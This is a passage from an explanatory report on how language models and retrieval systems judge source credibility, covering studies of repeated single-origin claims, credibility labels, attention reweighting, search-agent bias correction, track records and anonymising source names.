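In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models do this without being told to. They wrote 100 sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In each set, all the pages repeated a claim that came from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented 96 per cent of these claims as established fact. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none of them that way, but still accepted more than 90 per cent of similar claims backed by independent primary records.

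The weak sources had often given themselves away by their wording, so the researchers ran a second test in which every page used the same neutral style. They changed only two citations in each set, so that the pages depended on either one origin or two independent ones. The table shows how many of 100 claims each model presented as established:

| Model | One origin | Two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
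| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Of the twelve models tested, only the first three responded strongly to who had cited whom. Claude Haiku had done nearly as well as Opus in the first test, so it must have been responding mainly to the weak source's wording.

Weaker models need the citations and an explicit statement of what type of source each claim rests on. GPT-4o-mini presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established even with a full list of which page cited which. When the researchers also told it the source types, it presented none as established. They then had Claude Opus judge each claim's origin once, and gave four cheaper OpenAI models its verdict and a short briefing, but not the pages. These models presented none of the 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

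The cheaper models followed the judging model's verdict even when it was wrong. When a deliberately poor judge gave them wrong verdicts, they presented the weak claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. A developer therefore has to test the judging model carefully on both weak and well-supported claims.

Tracing addresses the cause of the copying problem better than training a model to ignore repeated tables, because it can preserve agreement between independent sources. But it is harder on the open web than in this test, where every page listed its sources. A newspaper that took the MacMasters story from Wikipedia, for example, might not have said so. Software could look for similar wording and compare publication dates, but Jiao and colleagues warn that either signal can be missing or wrong.

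Statistical methods can instead try to infer which sources share errors from their pattern of answers. In a pilot for *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), 13 AI agents answered 128 yes-or-no questions. A majority vote was right 68.2 per cent of the time, and none of five more elaborate voting methods did significantly better. Choosing the agent that scored best on a separate half of the questions raised accuracy to 82.6 per cent. This suggests that checking agents against known answers works better than voting, but only two of the agents had received a relevant passage, and the best agent may just have been one of them.

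### Credibility labels and where they come from

A generator can also learn to give some passages less weight. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled retrieved passages as having high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the labelled passages and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then trained smaller models to produce such explanations.

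The test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with three fake articles for every genuine one. Without labels, Mistral 7B answered 20.4 per cent correctly, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding labels to its input raised this to 31.5 per cent, and training it with labels raised it to 61.3 per cent. For Llama 2 7B, the three figures were 17.9, 21.3 and 44.2 per cent. But another copy of Llama, trained on the same questions without labels, reached roughly 40 per cent when tested with them, so most of Llama's gain probably came from the extra training in general.

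The training labels measured only how well a passage matched the question, but the labels in the news test also depended on the source. Articles from "reputable news websites" were assigned high source reliability, and fake articles, which language models had written for the experiment, were assigned low source reliability. The researchers knew which articles were fake, but a real system would not. A system that copied this rule would give a reputable newspaper's article a high source score even when the article was wrong.

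Better labels would help a good deal. On three other sets of questions, Pan and colleagues replaced the retriever's labels with ones that marked exactly the passages needed for the answer. The smaller Llama model's accuracy rose by an average of 14.4 points.

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses credibility scores without any training. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that set how much each earlier word influences the next one it writes. The method multiplies a head's attention to each passage by that passage's credibility, then rescales the results so they still add up to 1. It does this only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, the researchers gave the model 100 questions with a false passage, reduced one head's attention to that passage at a time, and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell.

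They then tested the method with four passages from Wikipedia and one false passage written by GPT-3.5. On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B scored 64.3 per cent with the Wikipedia passages alone and 36.8 per cent once the false passage was added. The table shows how far three uses of credibility scores restored its accuracy:

| Use of the scores | Perfect scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
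| State them in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Drop low-scoring passages | not tested | 57.7% |
| Reduce attention to low-scoring passages | 64.4% | 62.2% |

With perfect scores, dropping the false passage would leave only the four from Wikipedia, which gave 64.3 per cent, so changing the model's attention gained almost nothing over dropping the passage. With GPT-3.5's scores, it gained 4.5 points, and 1.4 to 2.6 points for the two other models tested. Keeping doubtful passages helps more when the scores are imperfect, because a passage with a low score may contain the right answer.

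The method can exaggerate small differences between sources because it rescales the scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. Scores of 9, 8 and 7 would become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the chosen heads would ignore the third passage completely even though it scored nearly as well as the others. If the scores came from publishers' names, the heads would always ignore the passage from the least famous source. Like removing an endorsement direction, the method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so developers can't apply it to models they reach only through an API.

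### Correcting for what a search agent opened

A research agent chooses which documents to open as it goes, and its early finds influence its later choices. If it opens three famous sites that agree, it may search for more of the same and stop before it reaches a dissenting page. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate what the agent would have concluded from all the available documents.

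Each document gets a score from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it). Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document. The method then corrects the average prediction with the documents the agent opened:

estimate = P + (1/K) · Σ e/(N·p·s)

P is the average prediction for all N documents, and K is the maximum number of documents the agent may open. For each opened document, e is its actual score minus its predicted score, p is the probability that the agent would choose it, and s is the probability that the search would last that long. Dividing by p gives less weight to documents the agent was likely to choose.

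Suppose there are ten documents with an average prediction of 0.1, and the agent always opens two. The first had a 40 per cent chance of being chosen and scores 0.8 against a prediction of 0.4. The second had a 5 per cent chance and scores −0.4 against a prediction of 0. The plain average of the two scores is 0.2, which favours the claim. The correction adds (0.1 − 0.8)/2, or −0.35, to the average prediction, giving −0.25. Because estimates from so few documents vary widely, the method keeps only part of the correction. Keeping half gives about −0.08, so the balance of evidence no longer favours the claim.

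The researchers ran a public research agent 216 times on 36 disputed claims. In half the runs, the supporting documents came first in the search results, and in the other half the opposing ones did. After two documents, the method's average error was 0.229, compared with 0.573 for a plain average of the opened documents. The difference between the two search orders fell by 87.2 per cent.

Most of that gain came from the predictions. Using them without the opened documents gave an average error of 0.240 and no difference between the two orders. The correction helped more in a test on 200 medical questions, where the average error was 0.257 for predictions alone, 0.174 for the plain average and 0.158 for the full method.

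This method could in principle correct for an agent that opens too many prestigious pages, although Xiao and colleagues varied the order of the evidence and not the fame of its sources. It cannot correct for pages that never entered the pool. It also estimates the average of the pool rather than the truth, so a pool with ten copies of the MacMasters story and one debunking would still support MacMasters, although the framework allows weights that count copied documents once. For now it is a way to audit a search, since it produces a number and does not rewrite the agent's report. It also needs a fixed list of documents and a record of every selection probability, which an agent on the open web would not normally have.

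### A title against a track record

A designer could also show a model how often each source has been right. It is hard to say whether this would outweigh the source's status, but the closest experiment is encouraging for recent models. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), models had to choose between a human expert, such as a cardiologist, and an algorithm.

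In the first part, eight models from 2024 rated how much they would trust each one on 27 tasks, with no information about performance. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

In the second part, the models received ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two predictors was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them. The researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with newer models from the same companies. The table gives the chance of a bet on the better predictor, calculated from the regressions in the paper:

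| Better predictor | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |
| Algorithm | 78% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |

The 2024 models expressed more trust in experts but tended to bet on the algorithm, even when the expert had the much better record. The 2026 models mostly bet on the predictor with the better record. They did slightly better when that predictor was the algorithm, though the difference was just short of statistically significant. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the 2024 models had no consistent preference between them, which suggests that the labels caused the earlier bias.

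These results suggest that a clear track record can outweigh a title, but a human expert and an algorithm differ in more than prestige. A more direct test would give a famous publisher a poor record and an unknown site a good one. Records would also have to be longer when sources are closer in quality. If one source is right 90 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, the weaker one will do at least as well over ten questions about one time in five. Someone would also have to check the answers separately for each subject.

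### Hiding names while comparing claims

Hiding sources' names is the most direct way to stop those names from influencing a comparison, and it works better than telling a model to be unbiased. But names can also help a model avoid unreliable pages, so a sensible design would restore them later.

For the toaster question, the pipeline would first give the model two passages labelled only 1 and 2. The model would write down each passage's claim and evidence, here a bare statement in one and an interview with the hoaxer in the other. It would then receive the sources' names, with any checked track records, and decide how much to adjust its assessment. The written comparison would make a lack of evidence harder to overlook when the source is famous. Song and colleagues tested hiding names, but they did not test this sequence or its effect on accuracy.

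Evidence from academic publishing gives some support for the first step. Howell and colleagues describe a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities from reviewers lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. The trial is good evidence that the names had helped those authors, but not that the journal chose better papers once names were hidden.

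Hiding names doesn't always hide who wrote a text. The trial's reviewers could sometimes have guessed, since people often recognise well-known authors from their work. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models could also link a title and abstract to one of five possible authors, mainly by matching the topic to each person's research. The models were less accurate when all five worked on closely related subjects.

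A system should remove publishers' names and addresses from the source labels but leave the names of people and places in the passage, because hiding those can cause wrong answers. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly answered "United Kingdom" when asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After software replaced "Europe" with a tag, the model answered with a made-up tag.

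### Showing readers the disagreement

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, an answer can present the conflicting claims with their sources. To do this, a system first has to notice that its sources disagree. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) had a model answer real questions from transplant patients using handbooks from different institutions, and a second model classified how the answers related. With better retrieval, they found far more disagreement than earlier estimates had suggested. A system that retrieved only the most prestigious institution's handbook would hide this disagreement from patients. The study didn't test whether patients make better decisions when they know about it.

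Users seem to want this kind of information. In *Context, Credibility, and Control* (2025), they rated the usefulness of a feature that listed extra sources by political leaning at 4.6 out of 5 on average. But people can like a feature that doesn't make them more accurate. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) valued links to sources but said checking them could take a lot of effort, and some took the links as a sign that the system had actively gathered evidence. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a controlled study of explanations attached to RAG answers, found that users' trust did not always match the quality of the answer.

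Outside ratings require less work from the reader. When a ChatGPT answer cites the Russian state news agency TASS, NewsGuard's browser extension, updated in May 2026, shows subscribers the agency's score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". NewsGuard runs this service itself, and its announcement describes no role for OpenAI or Google. The score appears beside a finished answer, so it cannot change which sources the chatbot used.

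The announcement reports no test of whether the scores help readers reject false claims. A low score could help them reject false claims from a site that regularly publishes them, but a high score could make them less likely to question a good newspaper's rare mistake. A trial could measure both effects by giving all readers the same answers, showing the scores to only some of them, and including questions on which the highly rated source is wrong.
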